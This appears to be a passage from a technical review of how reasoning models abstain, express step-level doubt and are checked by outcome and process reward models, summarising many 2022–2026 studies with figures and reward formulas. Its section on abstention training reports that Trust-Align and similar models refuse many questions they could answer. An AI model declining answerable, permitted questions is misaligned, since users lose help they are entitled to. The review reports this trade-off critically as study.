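The 24% figure averages only two pairs of models, all from 2024 and early 2025 and far behind current ones. Both reasoning models learned by imitating the traces of other models, so comparing them with their counterparts doesn't directly test the effect of rewarding right answers. Better evidence of that effect comes from Tülu 3, a family of models whose developers released a copy after each stage of training. Abstention got worse after the reinforcement learning stage, which rewarded correct answers that a program could check. Also, most of the questions test whether a model detects that something is missing, which is different from detecting a gap in its own proof.

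The models often expressed doubt in their reasoning traces but then gave definite answers, so the judge found more expressions of uncertainty when it read the traces as well as the final responses. However, the models also expressed doubt about questions they could answer. Counting those doubts as abstentions produced more false alarms, especially for s1.1, whose training encourages it to write "Wait" and criticise its own work.

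### Newer models and the cost of caution

Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, found the same pattern in newer open models. They compared the reasoning and ordinary versions of six models with roughly 4 to 32 billion parameters. The prompt warned that information might be missing and asked the models to stop as soon as they noticed a gap. Even so, the reasoning versions were better at answering than at abstaining, by a wider margin than the ordinary versions.

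People recognised unanswerable questions more reliably than any of the reasoning models did. The comparison somewhat favours people, because the 83 participants saw examples beforehand and only had to choose between "Answerable" and "Not definitively answerable". The models had to point out themselves, in free text, that a question was unanswerable, although the warning in the prompt made this easier.

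The models usually noticed the missing information within about the first quarter of the trace, but they kept reasoning and often gave an answer anyway. Tsvilodub and colleagues therefore added a training penalty for reasoning that continues after the trace has established whether anything important is missing. Across four models, abstention performance rose by 14.7% on average and traces became 44% shorter, while the models kept their ability to answer ordinary questions. The test questions were new to the models but came from the same two benchmarks as the training questions, so the improvement may be smaller on other benchmarks.

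Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro (2026), in *DECLINECRAFT*, tested 27 models on the video game Minecraft. They wrote 300 questions about features that the game's online encyclopedia documented only after March 2025, and 700 about older features. Thirteen of the models let a user turn reasoning on or off, so each could be tested both ways with no difference in training. When the models had no documents to consult, turning reasoning on significantly reduced correct abstention in eight of the thirteen, by 14 percentage points on average, and significantly increased it in none. With documents, the effect varied from model to model. Newer and larger models were no better at abstaining, although larger ones answered more questions correctly.

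With reasoning on, models often gave a confident false answer instead of admitting they didn't know. One question asked how much protection copper horse armor gives in a game. Qwen3 32B, with reasoning on, replied that the item was not a recognised part of the game and "would provide 0 armor points". The real figure is 4. Thakur and colleagues do not count such a reply as an abstention, because the model could not have known whether the item existed. When they did count these replies, their conclusion about reasoning changed. The result therefore shows that reasoning changes how models respond to a gap in their knowledge, not that it stops them noticing something odd.

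Training a model specifically to abstain can make it much better at declining unanswerable questions, but can also make it refuse many questions it could answer. In the same tests, with five retrieved passages per question, a 3-billion-parameter model correctly abstained on 35.7% of the unanswerable questions. A version called Trust-Align, trained to decline when its sources were insufficient, correctly abstained on 89.3%. However, Trust-Align attempted only 43.6% of the answerable questions. The search had found the relevant passage for 91% of the answerable questions, so most of Trust-Align's refusals there were on questions it could have answered.

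Thakur and colleagues found similar trade-offs in two other models trained to abstain. All three models gave up about as many answers as models with comparable abstention rates but no such training, so the training made them more cautious but no better at telling which questions they could answer.

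## How can a model mark the steps it doubts?

Training a model to mark the steps it doubts seems to require a record of which steps were wrong. This takes far more work to collect than a record of which answers were right, which is all that's needed to train a model to state an accurate confidence after its answer. Most methods therefore use a substitute for the record of wrong steps, such as the final answer, sampled continuations or an automatic judge, and the choice of substitute determines what a mark means.

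### A marker during the reasoning

Guo and colleagues trained models to express both forms of doubt on factual questions. One version states a confidence after its answer and is trained with the same reward as in RLCR. Across five question sets, its accuracy rose from 24.5% to 27.4%, and the average gap between confidence and accuracy fell from 0.36 to 0.04. The share of wrong answers with a confidence above 50% fell from 88.5% to 3.2%. Rescaling the original model's confidence without retraining the model left more than half of its wrong answers above 50%.

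The other version is prompted to write an "uncertain" marker during its reasoning whenever it is uncertain about a fact. Its reward depends on whether the final answer is right and whether the marker appears anywhere in the response.

| | Right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| No marker | 5 | −2 |
| Marker | 3.5 | 0 |

A further penalty for using the marker more than twice discourages the model from marking everything.

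Guo and colleagues describe the marker as a sign of a high-risk reasoning state, but only the reward defines that state. If the answer has a probability p of being right, the average reward is 7p − 2 without the marker and 3.5p with it. Using the marker therefore gives a higher average reward when p is below 4/7, or about 57%. For example, when p is 30%, the average reward is 1.05 with the marker and 0.10 without it. When p is 80%, it is 2.8 with the marker and 3.6 without it.

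The reward is the same wherever the marker appears. In practice, the first marker could appear anywhere in the response, so the model expresses doubt before it finishes, though not necessarily at the faulty step.

Guo and colleagues use the marker to trigger retrieval, in which a search system finds relevant documents and passes them to the model. A probe, which is a small classifier, uses the model's internal activations around the first marker to determine whether a search starts. The 88% recall they report is for the marker and probe together. In a separate test on six sets of questions, the marker appeared in 58.7% of wrong answers, up from 38.0% before training. Accuracy rose from 17.7% to 28.5%, but better formatting could account for most of the gain, because the share of responses that ended with a proper answer line rose from 59% to almost 100%.

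On 2,500 questions, the two forms were about equally good at deciding when to search. The version that gave a final confidence searched on 48.1% of questions and got 41.6% right, while the version that used the marker searched on 61.4% and got 40.9% right. The untrained model, given the same two prompts, got 21.8% and 20.5% right, respectively.

However, this comparison didn't test the marker's main advantage. Each model answered first, searched if its signal triggered a search, and then answered again, so the marker couldn't stop the model from building on a bad step.

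Confidence training left the model's internal representations almost unchanged, which suggests that the original model already had a rough signal of its own reliability but rarely expressed it. Marker training changed the later layers much more.

### A number at every step

The simplest alternative is to ask the model for its confidence after each step. This works with any model and adds little text, but the numbers are not very informative. *Mind the Generation Process* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested this on school mathematics problems with three small models from 2023 and 2024. The average AUROC was between 0.57 and 0.67, compared with 0.73 to 0.78 for FineCE, the paper's own method.

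FineCE trains the model to estimate, at any point in a solution, the probability that it will reach the right final answer from there. To create the training labels, Han and colleagues cut a solution off partway, have the model finish it many times, and record how often the answer is right. Suppose seven of ten continuations succeed from the end of step 11, but only three of ten from the end of step 12. The labels are then 0.7 and 0.3, and the drop suggests that step 12 made a right answer less likely.

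But these labels are forecasts, so they can be wrong about a step. If the model usually corrects the mistake in step 12, the success rate barely falls and the bad step gets a good label. A sound step can get a poor label if it leads into a difficult calculation.

Collecting the labels takes a lot of sampling. Branching from every continuation would require 11,110 solutions per problem, with ten continuations at every cut and three rounds of cutting. Han and colleagues group similar partial solutions and continue only one from each group, which would reduce the total to 100 with three groups per round. When using the trained model, they save computation by asking for an estimate only at the end of a paragraph, every 50 tokens or so, or where the next word is especially uncertain.

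Han and colleagues conclude that FineCE can reliably predict success from about a third of the way through a response, but their results for early predictions are weaker than this suggests. After the first paragraph, FineCE's AUROC on the school problems was between 0.66 and 0.74, compared with 0.56 to 0.65 for asking the model directly.

### Reading doubt from inside the model

A model's internal state may contain signs of an error that its text doesn't show. *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right* (2025) uses these signs to predict whether an answer is correct. *Deep Hidden Cognition Facilitates Reliable Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) uses them to score each step and steer the reasoning towards higher-scoring steps.

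Ni, Fadeeva and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning with Confidence*, attach a small network called an uncertainty head to an otherwise unchanged model. For every token in a step, the head takes in how strongly the model attended to the preceding few tokens and which next tokens the model gave high probability. It averages this information over the step and outputs the probability that the step is wrong. The head has fewer than 10 million parameters, while the model has 8 billion.

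This method uses labels for individual steps. The model wrote about 32,000 solutions to 10,800 mathematics problems, and a judge labelled each step after seeing the correct final answer. The judge was either the model that had written the solutions or the larger DeepSeek-R1. Heads trained on either judge's labels performed about equally well.

Ni and colleagues measured how well the heads found wrong steps by the area under the precision–recall curve, which is roughly the average precision as the threshold for flagging a step loosens. On competition mathematics, random flagging scored 0.17, which is about the share of steps that were wrong. The best signal that needed no training scored 0.26, the self-labelled head scored 0.53, and a process reward model about 750 times the size of the head scored 0.59. The heads did slightly better than the best process reward models on planning tasks, which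 neither had trained on.

The heads did much worse on proofs, scoring 0.24 to 0.26 on undergraduate proofs, compared with 0.15 for random flagging. The proof labels are also doubtful, because the judge's labels differed from human labels on 13% of the 193 proof steps that Ni and colleagues checked by hand. That is nearly as high as the 15% of steps that the judge labelled as wrong in the test.

The head learns which internal patterns accompany steps that the judge labels wrong, and those patterns need not be hesitation. MBZUAI's *Verifying language model reasoning from the inside out* (2026), an account of the same work by one of the universities behind it, therefore goes beyond the evidence when it compares the method to a lie detector that shows whether a model is hesitating. The method's practical advantage is that it ran 2.6 to 25 times faster than the process reward models when used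 to choose among possible next steps.

### Comparing a step with other attempts

Someone who cannot see inside a model can still score its steps by comparing many of its solutions to the same problem. In *Diagnosing Multi-step Reasoning Failures in Black-box LLMs via Stepwise Confidence Attribution*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) collect 20 solutions to each problem and separate those that reach the right answer. These correct solutions tend to share intermediate results, even when they order the steps differently. A step gets a high confidence score if it resembles something in most of the correct solutions, and a low score if it has no counterpart in them.

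The simplest version compares only the meaning of the steps. A second version represents each solution as a graph, with intermediate results as points and the operations between them as links. It then finds the largest structure the solution shares with each correct one. The shared part typically covered about 80% of the graph for correct solutions and about 40% for incorrect ones. Liu and colleagues then train a small network to predict which steps belong to the shared part, so it can score a new solution without knowing the right answer.

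The graph version separated right steps from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.69 to 0.79 on school problems, depending on the model, but only 0.58 to 0.69 on competition problems. Four signals based on the models' word probabilities scored 0.61 or lower on all three sets of questions.

If nobody knows the right answer, the model's most common answer can be used instead. On questions that require several facts, this substitution hardly affected the AUROC for Phi-4, whose most common answers were usually right. For Llama 3.1 8B, whose most common answers were usually wrong, it lowered the AUROC from 0.65 to 0.57.

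Agreement is poor evidence of correctness when most attempts make the same mistake. If all 20 attempts at a proof skip the odd values of n, the flawed lemma will look like part of the consensus. An attempt that handles odd n with an unusual but valid argument may get a low score for it. The method therefore suits problems that the model can often solve, and helps much less with a research problem that it has never solved.

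The scores can still help models fix mistakes. When Liu and colleagues told models that an answer was wrong and asked them to try again, adding the confidence scores for each step raised the success rate by up to 13.5%. This benefit depends on somebody already knowing that the answer is wrong.

### Claims in a long answer

A biography or an encyclopedia entry contains many separate claims, and a single confidence score for the whole text gives readers little information about any one of them. In *Think Through Uncertainty*, Liu and Wang (2026) train a model to list its claims with a confidence score for each before it writes the final text. A doubtful date of birth, for example, might get a score of 0.3. The system, called CURE, then leaves out claims that score below a chosen threshold and prints the scores next to the ones it keeps.

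The labels come from an automatic checker that searches for evidence about each claim. Training has three stages. The first teaches the model to write relevant, verifiable claims. In the second, another model corrects the confidences in a response without changing the claims, and the first model learns to prefer the corrected version. The third rewards the model for true claims but ignores the tokens that express confidence, so it can't undo the second stage. The model gains 1 point for each true claim and loses 0.6 points for every claim, true or false, so a claim is worth including only if it has more than a 60% chance of being true.

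When Liu and Wang also tried rewarding truth and calibration together, about 95% of the resulting confidences were above 0.9. As training made more claims true, high confidence became a safe choice for almost every claim. The reinforcement learning method also compared whole responses that contained different claims, so differences in truth outweighed differences in calibration. The second stage avoids this because the two versions it compares make the same claims.

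On a general test of factual accuracy, 84.4% of CURE's claims were correct, compared with 77.1% for a competing method that trained only for factual quality. CURE's AUROC, which measures how well its confidence separates true claims from false ones, was 0.67, up from 0.54 for the original model. For biographies, accuracy rose from 45.7% to 65.9%, but AUROC fell slightly, from 0.69 to 0.68. The model makes fewer false claims, but its confidence is still a mediocre indicator of which claims are false.

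Leaving out doubtful claims works for biographies because most of their claims stand alone, so a biography is still useful without a birth date. Removing a doubtful step from a proof leaves a gap, so the overseer needs the model to keep the step and state its confidence in it.

### Supervising confidence along the way

Confidence in partial solutions can also be part of the reward when a model is trained to reason. Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *Process Supervision of Confidence Margin for Calibrated LLM Reasoning*, stop a reasoning trace at several points and make the model answer immediately, several times at each point. The share of right answers at each point measures how solvable the problem has become. A probe predicts that share from the model's internal state at the same point.

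The model gets its usual reward for a right final answer, plus a small bonus proportional to a difference between two averages. The first is the probe's average confidence at points where at least half the forced answers are right, and the second is its average confidence at the other points. For example, if the share of forced answers that are right at four points is 0.2, 0.4, 0.7 and 0.9, and the probe gives 0.5, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, the average is 0.70 for the last two points and 0.45 for the first two. The difference is 0.25, so with a weight of 0.1, the bonus adds 0.025 to a reward of 1. Because the bonus depends on the difference between the averages, no single prediction has to be exact.

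The best evidence that supervision during reasoning helps comes from a comparison in which every version used the same kind of probe. On the AIME 2025 competition problems, penalising squared error only at the end left a gap of 0.32 between confidence and accuracy. Penalising it throughout the trace reduced the gap to 0.17, and the margin reduced it to 0.12. Accuracy was 36.6%, 35.0% and 36.0% respectively. Those differences mean little with only thirty problems, but the gap followed the same order on two other sets of problems. On the easier MATH-500 problems, however, the margin's gap was 0.13, compared with 0.07 for the confidence that an RLCR model stated. Because the probe scores everything written so far, a low score doesn't show that the latest step is the doubtful one.

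Lee and Lee (2026), in *RL-ARC*, have the model state two numbers instead: a confidence a in its answer and a confidence r in its reasoning. The reward is

Right answer: R = 1 − (1 − a)² − λ₁(a − r)²

Wrong answer: R = −a² − λ₂r²

where λ₁ and λ₂ set the weight of the reasoning confidence. Without the last term in each line, this is the RLCR reward.

Lee and Lee intend r to reflect whether the reasoning is sound, but the reward does not depend on whether it is. If a model reaches the right answer through a faulty lemma, it gets the highest reward by stating full confidence in both the answer and the reasoning. The reward also favours understating confidence. For example, if an answer has a 60% chance of being right and both weights are 0.5, the average reward is highest when the model states 54% for the answer and 32% for the reasoning.

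That bias may explain part of the improvement, because it offsets overconfidence. On subjects outside the training data, RL-ARC reduced Qwen2.5-7B's gap between confidence and accuracy from RLCR's 0.20 to 0.16, but the AUROC stayed at 0.54. Lowering confidence in general would have that effect. Removing the penalty for wrong answers raised the gap back to 0.21. The benefit was larger for the newer Qwen3-8B, with a gap of 0.17 instead of 0.22 and an AUROC of 0.69 instead of 0.66. On that model, RL-ARC also outperformed Wu and colleagues' method, which combines confidences stated throughout the solution. Their method had a gap of 0.31 and an AUROC of 0.60.

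### What each method requires

Unless the developer adds another method, a customer of a commercial model can only ask for a confidence at each step or compare repeated solutions. The other methods require training the model or reading its internal state. A model can state its doubts in the proof itself and give a reason, such as "the argument is vague for odd n". A score from a head or a probe comes without a reason, and readers see it only if somebody builds a way to display it.

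| Method | What supplies the labels | Access needed | Main cost | Origin of the signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Uncertain" marker | Whether the final answer is right | Training; internal state for the probe | Reinforcement learning | Model's statement, plus a probe for retrieval |
| Asking at each step | None | Prompts only | Slightly longer output | Model's statement |
| FineCE | Success rate of sampled continuations | Training | Many continuations per training problem | Trained model's statement |
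| Uncertainty heads | A judge model that sees the right answer | Internal state | About 32,000 labelled solutions, then very little | Read from the model |
| Stepwise Confidence Attribution | Right answers, or a majority vote | Written solutions only | 20 solutions per problem | Comparison of solutions |
| CURE | Evidence from a search | Training | Three training stages and many searches | Model's statement |
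| Confidence margin | Success rate of forced answers | Training and internal state | Repeated forced answers during training | Read from the model |
| RL-ARC | Whether the final answer is right | Training | Reinforcement learning | Model's statement |

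## Do verifiers judge better step by step or on the whole solution?

A verifier is a person or model that judges someone else's solution. An overseer who doesn't trust a model's doubts about its own work can have a verifier check that work instead. An outcome reward model (ORM) gives the whole solution one score, while a process reward model (PRM) scores every step.

Outcome reward models (ORMs) and process reward models (PRMs) are usually language models trained further on other models' solutions. To train an ORM, developers sample many solutions to problems with known answers, check each final answer automatically, and teach the model to predict whether it is correct. Training a PRM requires labels for which steps are right, and no simple program can produce those for ordinary written mathematics.

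Either verifier is most often used for best-of-N selection, in which a model writes N solutions to a problem, the verifier scores them, and the system returns the one with the highest score. A PRM's step scores must first be combined into a single number, usually their product or minimum. Researchers then report how often the returned answer is right, which measures how well a verifier chooses among solutions but not whether it can locate the error in a bad one.

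### The first comparisons

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) compared the two kinds of verifier on the school math problems in GSM8K. A 70-billion-parameter model wrote 96 solutions to each problem. To train the PRM, people marked the first major mistake in 1,560 solutions. Steps before the mistake counted as right and the rest as wrong.

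The two verifiers chose answers about equally well. The error rate was 14.8% with the ORM and 14.1% with the PRM, compared with 22.3% for a majority vote among the 96 answers. People also checked the reasoning in selected solutions that had the right answer. They found at least one wrong step in 11.4% of the solutions selected by majority vote, 4.4% of those selected by the ORM and 3.5% of those selected by the PRM. The last two figures are too noisy to show which verifier is better, since the ORM's ranges from 0.6% to 8.3% depending on whether both raters or only one had to find a mistake.

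The ORM had apparently learned to check steps without any step labels. Its predictions after each step agreed with the human step labels 85% of the time, but with its own training labels only 77%. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a sound step is easier than working out the answer. They warn that this may be specific to mathematics, where wrong steps rarely lead to right answers. Comparing the ORM with the PRM also understates the difference between the two kinds of label, because the PRM started from the trained ORM and so had learned from both.

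Verifier scores can also determine when a model abstains. Withholding the 30% of answers with the lowest scores from a process reward model (PRM) cut the error rate among the rest from 14.1% to 2.7%.

In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) found a much larger advantage for step labels. They used GPT-4 as the base model, harder competition problems and far more human labels. Their dataset, PRM800K, has 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions. They mostly gave labellers wrong solutions that the current PRM rated highly, because each contained a mistake the PRM had missed. The resulting PRM chose a right answer on 78.2% of 500 test problems. The ORM did only slightly better than majority voting, and the PRM's lead grew with the number of candidate solutions.

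The large ORM and PRM were trained on different solutions, so Lightman and colleagues ran a fairer test with smaller verifiers, all trained on the same solutions. They used the large PRM in place of human labellers. Step labels gave the best results at every amount of data. Whole-solution labels from the large PRM came second, ahead of labels from checking the final answer, probably because checking the answer rewards solutions that reach the correct answer by bad reasoning.

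The PRM's advantage also held on 234 questions from recent examinations in calculus, chemistry, physics and competition mathematics. It chose a right answer on 72.9%, compared with 63.8% for the ORM and 61.3% for a majority vote. These subjects are all close to mathematics, and OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* said it was unknown how far the results would generalise beyond mathematics.

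### Where step labels come from

Human labelling is slow and expensive, and the 800,000 labels in PRM800K cover only 12,000 problems. Many developers therefore use sampled continuations instead, as Han and colleagues did for FineCE. In a common version, a model finishes the solution eight times from a given step, and the step counts as correct if any attempt reaches the right answer.

Like FineCE's labels, these measure the chance of success, not whether the step is valid. Suppose step 4 of a calculation gives 7 × 8 as 54, and the model corrects the error in 30% of continuations. The chance that at least one of eight continuations succeeds is 1 − 0.7⁸, or 94%, so the false step will almost certainly get the label "right". Suppose step 9 of another solution is sound but leaves an integral that the model solves in only 5% of continuations. The chance that all eight fail is 0.95⁸, or 66%, so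 the sound step will probably get the label "wrong".

Scoring each step by its share of successes instead of a yes-or-no label doesn't help here, because the false step would get about 0.30 and the sound one about 0.05. A stronger model would finish the integral more often, but it would also correct the slip more often.

Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, correct both kinds of mistake. A language model reads each successful continuation, and if a later step explicitly revises the step in question, the continuation counts as a failure for that step. In the example, all the continuations that fix 7 × 8 = 54 would count as failures, so step 4 would be labeled "wrong".

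This correction can't fix the label on the sound step before the hard integral, because a failed continuation doesn't show which step was at fault. Xie and colleagues therefore train a PRM on the corrected labels, replace any label that differs greatly from the PRM's score, and train again. This works only if the PRM is usually right when the two differ that much.

With one 7-billion-parameter model writing the continuations, the judge's corrections raised agreement with the human labels in PRM800K from 61% to 68%, or to 71% with a larger judge. Even the corrected labels differed from the human labels on more than a quarter of the steps.

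A model can also check each step directly. In *ScalePRM*, Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) ran 16 independent checks of every solution and took a majority vote on each step. The votes agreed with the researchers' own labels on 89% of 788 steps, compared with 76% for a single check.

Showing the checker the right answer produced slightly worse training data than the votes did. Rahman and colleagues explain that the checker tends to pass flawed steps when the solution's final answer is right and to reject sound steps when it is wrong. The judge that labelled steps for Ni and colleagues' uncertainty heads was also shown the right answer, so its labels may have the same bias.

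A PRM can learn from final answers alone. Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, assume that a solution is wrong exactly when at least one step is wrong. After each step, their PRM estimates the probability that an error has occurred so far. Training combines these estimates into a prediction of whether the final answer is correct, and corrects the PRM when that prediction is wrong.

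Combining the step estimates by taking the highest one failed because the PRM learned to judge only at the last step and gave meaningless scores everywhere else, so it had become an ORM. Jia and colleagues instead use a weighted average, which favours high estimates but gives every step some weight. They acknowledge that the assumption behind the method is still false for solutions that reach a right answer by bad reasoning.

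### Finding the earliest error

ProcessBench tests whether a verifier can locate an error. It contains 3,400 solutions by 12 models to problems ranging from school to olympiad level, which human experts labeled. The verifier must identify the earliest wrong step or report that there is none, and it gets no credit for choosing a neighboring step.

The F1 score is the harmonic mean of a verifier's accuracy on solutions with an error and its accuracy on error-free solutions. A verifier that passes everything scores 0 because it is wrong on every solution with an error. On the Omni-MATH problems, which are among the hardest, GPT-4o located 45.2% of the errors and passed 65.6% of the error-free solutions, for an F1 of 53.5.

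*Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) recounts that in the benchmark's first results, early PRMs generalised poorly to problems harder than those in their training data. General language models prompted to criticise each step did better. PRMs trained on better labels have since caught up, as the average scores below show.

| Verifier | Source of its step labels | Average F1 |
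|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | Sampled continuations, then filtering | 73.5 |
| Rahman and colleagues, 14B | Majority vote of 16 checks | 67.5 |
| GPT-4o | None; prompted only | 61.9 |
| Xie and colleagues, 7B | Sampled continuations, then both corrections | 57.4 |
| Jia and colleagues, 7B | None; final answers only | 40.2 |
| Xie and colleagues, 7B, uncorrected | Sampled continuations | 30.4 |

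The table shows how much labels matter, but it doesn't measure how well the strongest current models locate errors, because GPT-4o dates from 2024 and the other verifiers are small. Scores also depend on problem difficulty. Xie and colleagues' corrected PRM scored 77.9 on school problems but 42.8 on Omni-MATH, and research mathematics is harder still.

### Can a PRM's score be read as a probability?

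A PRM score of 0.9 after step 12 could mean a 90% chance that the steps so far are right, or a 90% chance that the model will reach the right answer. Park, Greenewald and colleagues (2025), in *Know What You Don't Know*, tested the second reading. At many points in each solution, they compared the PRM's score with the share of sampled continuations that succeeded.

The scores were usually too high. For Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, the average gap between score and success rate on the MATH-500 problems was between 0.10 and 0.28, depending on which of six models wrote the solutions. On the harder 2024 and 2025 AIME problems, it was between 0.24 and 0.51.

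Part of this gap arises because the PRM was built to judge whether steps are valid, but here its scores are used to predict success. A flawless start on a very hard problem should get a high score for validity and a low one for likely success. The chance of success also depends on which model continues the solution, and the PRM doesn't have that information. The results show that an overseer can't use the scores as forecasts, but they don't show how well calibrated the scores are as judgments of the steps.

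Park and colleagues corrected the forecasts by retraining the PRM's output layer on measured success rates. The retrained PRM produced low, middle and high estimates for each point in a solution. The gap for the middle estimate was at most 0.15 on MATH-500 and 0.10 on AIME.

Calibration matters when the score determines how much work to do. If each attempt has a probability p of being right, the number of attempts needed for a probability C of at least one success is

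n = ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p)

To have a 99% chance of at least one right answer, the system needs two attempts if each has a 90% chance of being right, and 44 if each has a 10% chance. A score that greatly overestimates this chance therefore makes the system stop much too early. With a small Llama model on MATH-500, the original scores led to about one attempt per question, and 22.8% of the answers were right. With a fixed 64 attempts per question, 47.6% were right. Using the retrained PRM's low estimate, the system got 46.2% right with about two-thirds as many attempts.

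A verifier's verdict may also be uncertain. To test whether this uncertainty could be measured, Ye and colleagues had a 72-billion-parameter mathematics model from 2024 judge 1,152 steps from PRM800K. For each step, the model wrote ten critiques that each ended in a verdict on whether the step contained an error. They measured uncertainty as entropy, which is lowest when all ten critiques give the same verdict with high confidence and highest when they are evenly split.

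This measure separated right verdicts from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.68. When the model was shown its verdict along with ten alternatives, the probability it gave to the verdict being true had an AUROC of 0.33, worse than guessing. A person checking the judge's work would do better to start with the steps where its critiques disagree than with those where it reports low confidence.

The judge was weak. About 79% of its verdicts were right, but only 11% of the steps contained an error, so accepting every step would have given the right verdict 89% of the time.

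### Four verifiers in fourteen subjects

Most of the evidence for step scoring comes from mathematics. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling*, extended the comparison to 14 domains, including law, history, health and engineering. They used MMLU-Pro, a test with up to ten options per question, and trained four types of verifier:

- A discriminative ORM reads the solution and outputs one score.
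- A discriminative PRM outputs a score for every step, and the lowest one becomes the score of the solution.
- A generative ORM writes a critique of the solution and then answers "Yes" or "No" to whether the answer is correct. Its score is the probability of "Yes", averaged over ten critiques.
- A generative PRM writes a critique with a verdict on each step and stops at the first error. It then gives a final verdict, and its score is the average probability of "Yes".

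A 70-billion-parameter Llama model labelled the steps, and another model wrote the critiques for training. Lee and colleagues kept only the critiques whose verdicts matched the labels. The table shows how often each verifier chose a correct answer from 16 solutions, for two of the five models that wrote solutions.

| Method of choosing | Solutions by Llama 3.1 8B | Solutions by SmolLM3 3B |
|---|---|---|
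| Majority vote | 57.2% | 48.4% |
| Generative PRM | 64.3% | 59.7% |
| Discriminative PRM | 65.6% | 60.3% |
| Discriminative ORM | 65.4% | 61.1% |
| Generative ORM | 70.0% | 65.3% |
| Perfect choice | 86.1% | 83.8% |

The generative ORM was the most robust of the four verifiers, with the best overall results and no domain in which it fell notably behind the others. It also did best on a set of graduate-level science questions. On medical and legal examinations, it beat the generative PRM on one model's solutions and roughly matched it on another's. Its main drawback is speed, as it takes about 0.057 seconds per solution, compared with 0.0005 for either discriminative verifier.

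But the generative ORM is still prompted to verify the solution step by step before giving a verdict. When Lee and colleagues replaced the intermediate steps with steps from other solutions, both ORMs became much worse at judging answers, so they were not simply recognising the right option. The result favours reading every step and then giving one verdict over giving a binding verdict on each step.

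### Do noise and length explain the result?

Lee and colleagues attribute the PRMs' weakness to noisy step labels and to errors that compound as solutions get longer. Their mathematics results support the noisy-label explanation for discriminative verifiers. When they trained on the human labels in PRM800K, the discriminative PRM beat the discriminative ORM, as Lightman and colleagues had also found. Randomly flipping some of those labels made the PRM much worse. Relabelling steps in the 14-domain data with a different model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, raised the discriminative PRM's result from 65.6% to 66.6%, slightly above the discriminative ORM.

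Label noise is a weaker explanation for the generative PRM's poor results. The model tolerated flipped labels in mathematics, and relabelling raised its 14-domain result by only 0.6 points, leaving it more than 5 points behind the generative ORM. The relabelling was only a partial test, because a formatting problem limited it to about 60% of the labels.

Lee and colleagues also suggest that the generative PRM was trained on too few long solutions. A critique entered its training data only if it matched every step label up to the first error, and few critiques of long solutions did. Only 28% of the solutions remained, compared with 51% for the generative ORM. When they relaxed the rule, 45.5% remained, but the result improved by just 0.6 points. The missing solutions therefore can't account for most of the difference either, although long ones remained underrepresented.

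The argument about length has a mathematical part. Suppose a PRM multiplies T step probabilities, and let Δ be the difference between the logarithm of its product and the logarithm of the true probability. Lee and colleagues prove that

E[Δ²] ≥ (σ² − 2kρ)T

Here σ² is a lower bound on the average variance of the error in one step's logarithm. Errors more than k steps apart are uncorrelated, and ρ limits how much nearby errors can cancel. If the errors are independent with a standard deviation of 0.1, the error in the sum of the logarithms has a standard deviation of 0.2 after 4 steps and 1.0 after 100. After 100 steps, the product is typically off by a factor of nearly 3.

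They prove that an ORM's error has a limit that doesn't depend on the solution's length. But to get this limit, they assume that the noise in an ORM's score stays bounded however long the solution is, which is much of what they needed to show. They also assume that a right final answer means every step was right, which rules out solutions that recover from a mistake. And the proof uses the product of the step scores, whereas the discriminative PRM in the experiments used the minimum.

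The experimental evidence for compounding is stronger for the generative PRM than for the discriminative one. Both became worse than the ORMs at judging answers as solutions got longer. Across domains, however, the correlation between average solution length and improvement over majority voting was −0.61 for the generative PRM and only −0.06 for the discriminative PRM, compared with 0.32 and 0.40 for the two ORMs. With 14 domains, only the generative PRM's correlation is statistically significant at the 5% level, which requires a magnitude above about 0.53.

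Self-correction is the most convincing part of the explanation. In 15.3% of the ProcessBench solutions, at least one step is wrong but the final answer is right. The PRMs were particularly bad at predicting that these answers were right, and larger PRMs were worse than smaller ones. Their training labels stop at the first error, so they include no examples of a later step correcting an earlier one.

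### Choosing an answer and locating the error

If the overseer needs only the answer, it is a mistake to reject a solution that has a wrong step but the right answer. Rejecting it may be correct if the steps also have to be valid.

Verifiers that are better at locating errors are only modestly better at choosing answers. The two corrections by Xie and colleagues raised their PRM's ProcessBench score from 30.4 to 57.4. When the PRM chose among eight solutions by a 14-billion-parameter model, the corrections raised the share of right answers from 71.5% to 75.9%, about the same as a majority vote (75.8%). Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, which scored 73.5 on ProcessBench, reached 76.1%. Even a perfect verifier would have reached only 81.8%, so this test can show only small differences between good verifiers.

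Verifiers can also rank differently on the two tests. Jia and colleagues compared six ways of training a PRM from the same base model. Their own method came first on both tests, but the order of the others changed. PQM, which learns to rank steps, came second at locating errors with an F1 of 38.1, compared with 29.1 for SCAN, which filters noise from sampled labels. When the PRMs chose among solutions by three models, SCAN came second with an average of 54.2%, while PQM reached 52.0%.

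If the theorem is true, a verifier that only has to judge the conclusion should accept the twenty-step proof with the unproved odd case, while one that has to find the earliest error should stop at step 12. The generative ORM might also mention step 12 in its critique, but its training rewards only the verdict, and Lee and colleagues scored only its verdicts, so their results don't show how often its critiques identify the right step.

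## Does doubt voiced during reasoning predict a wrong answer?

An overseer could use the doubts a reasoning model voices as it works to find mistakes in the finished answer's reasoning or to stop a failing attempt early, without having to train and run a separate verifier. Two studies of step-by-step confidence appear to have conflicting results on whether this works.

Mavi, Jaroria and Sun (2025), in *Self-Evaluating LLMs for Multi-Step Tasks*, compared scoring each step with scoring the whole response. An 11-billion-parameter Llama model solved school math problems from GSM8K with a calculator, in about five steps each, and answered series of questions about passages from the CoQA dataset. CoQA conversations have 13.5 questions on average, and later questions often depend on earlier answers. Each scoring method gave one confidence score either to the whole response or to every step. When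 steps were scored separately, one doubtful step was enough to flag the response.

The table shows the AUROC for four of the seven methods. The trained scorer is another copy of the Llama model, which learned from labelled answers to predict whether a response or step is right.

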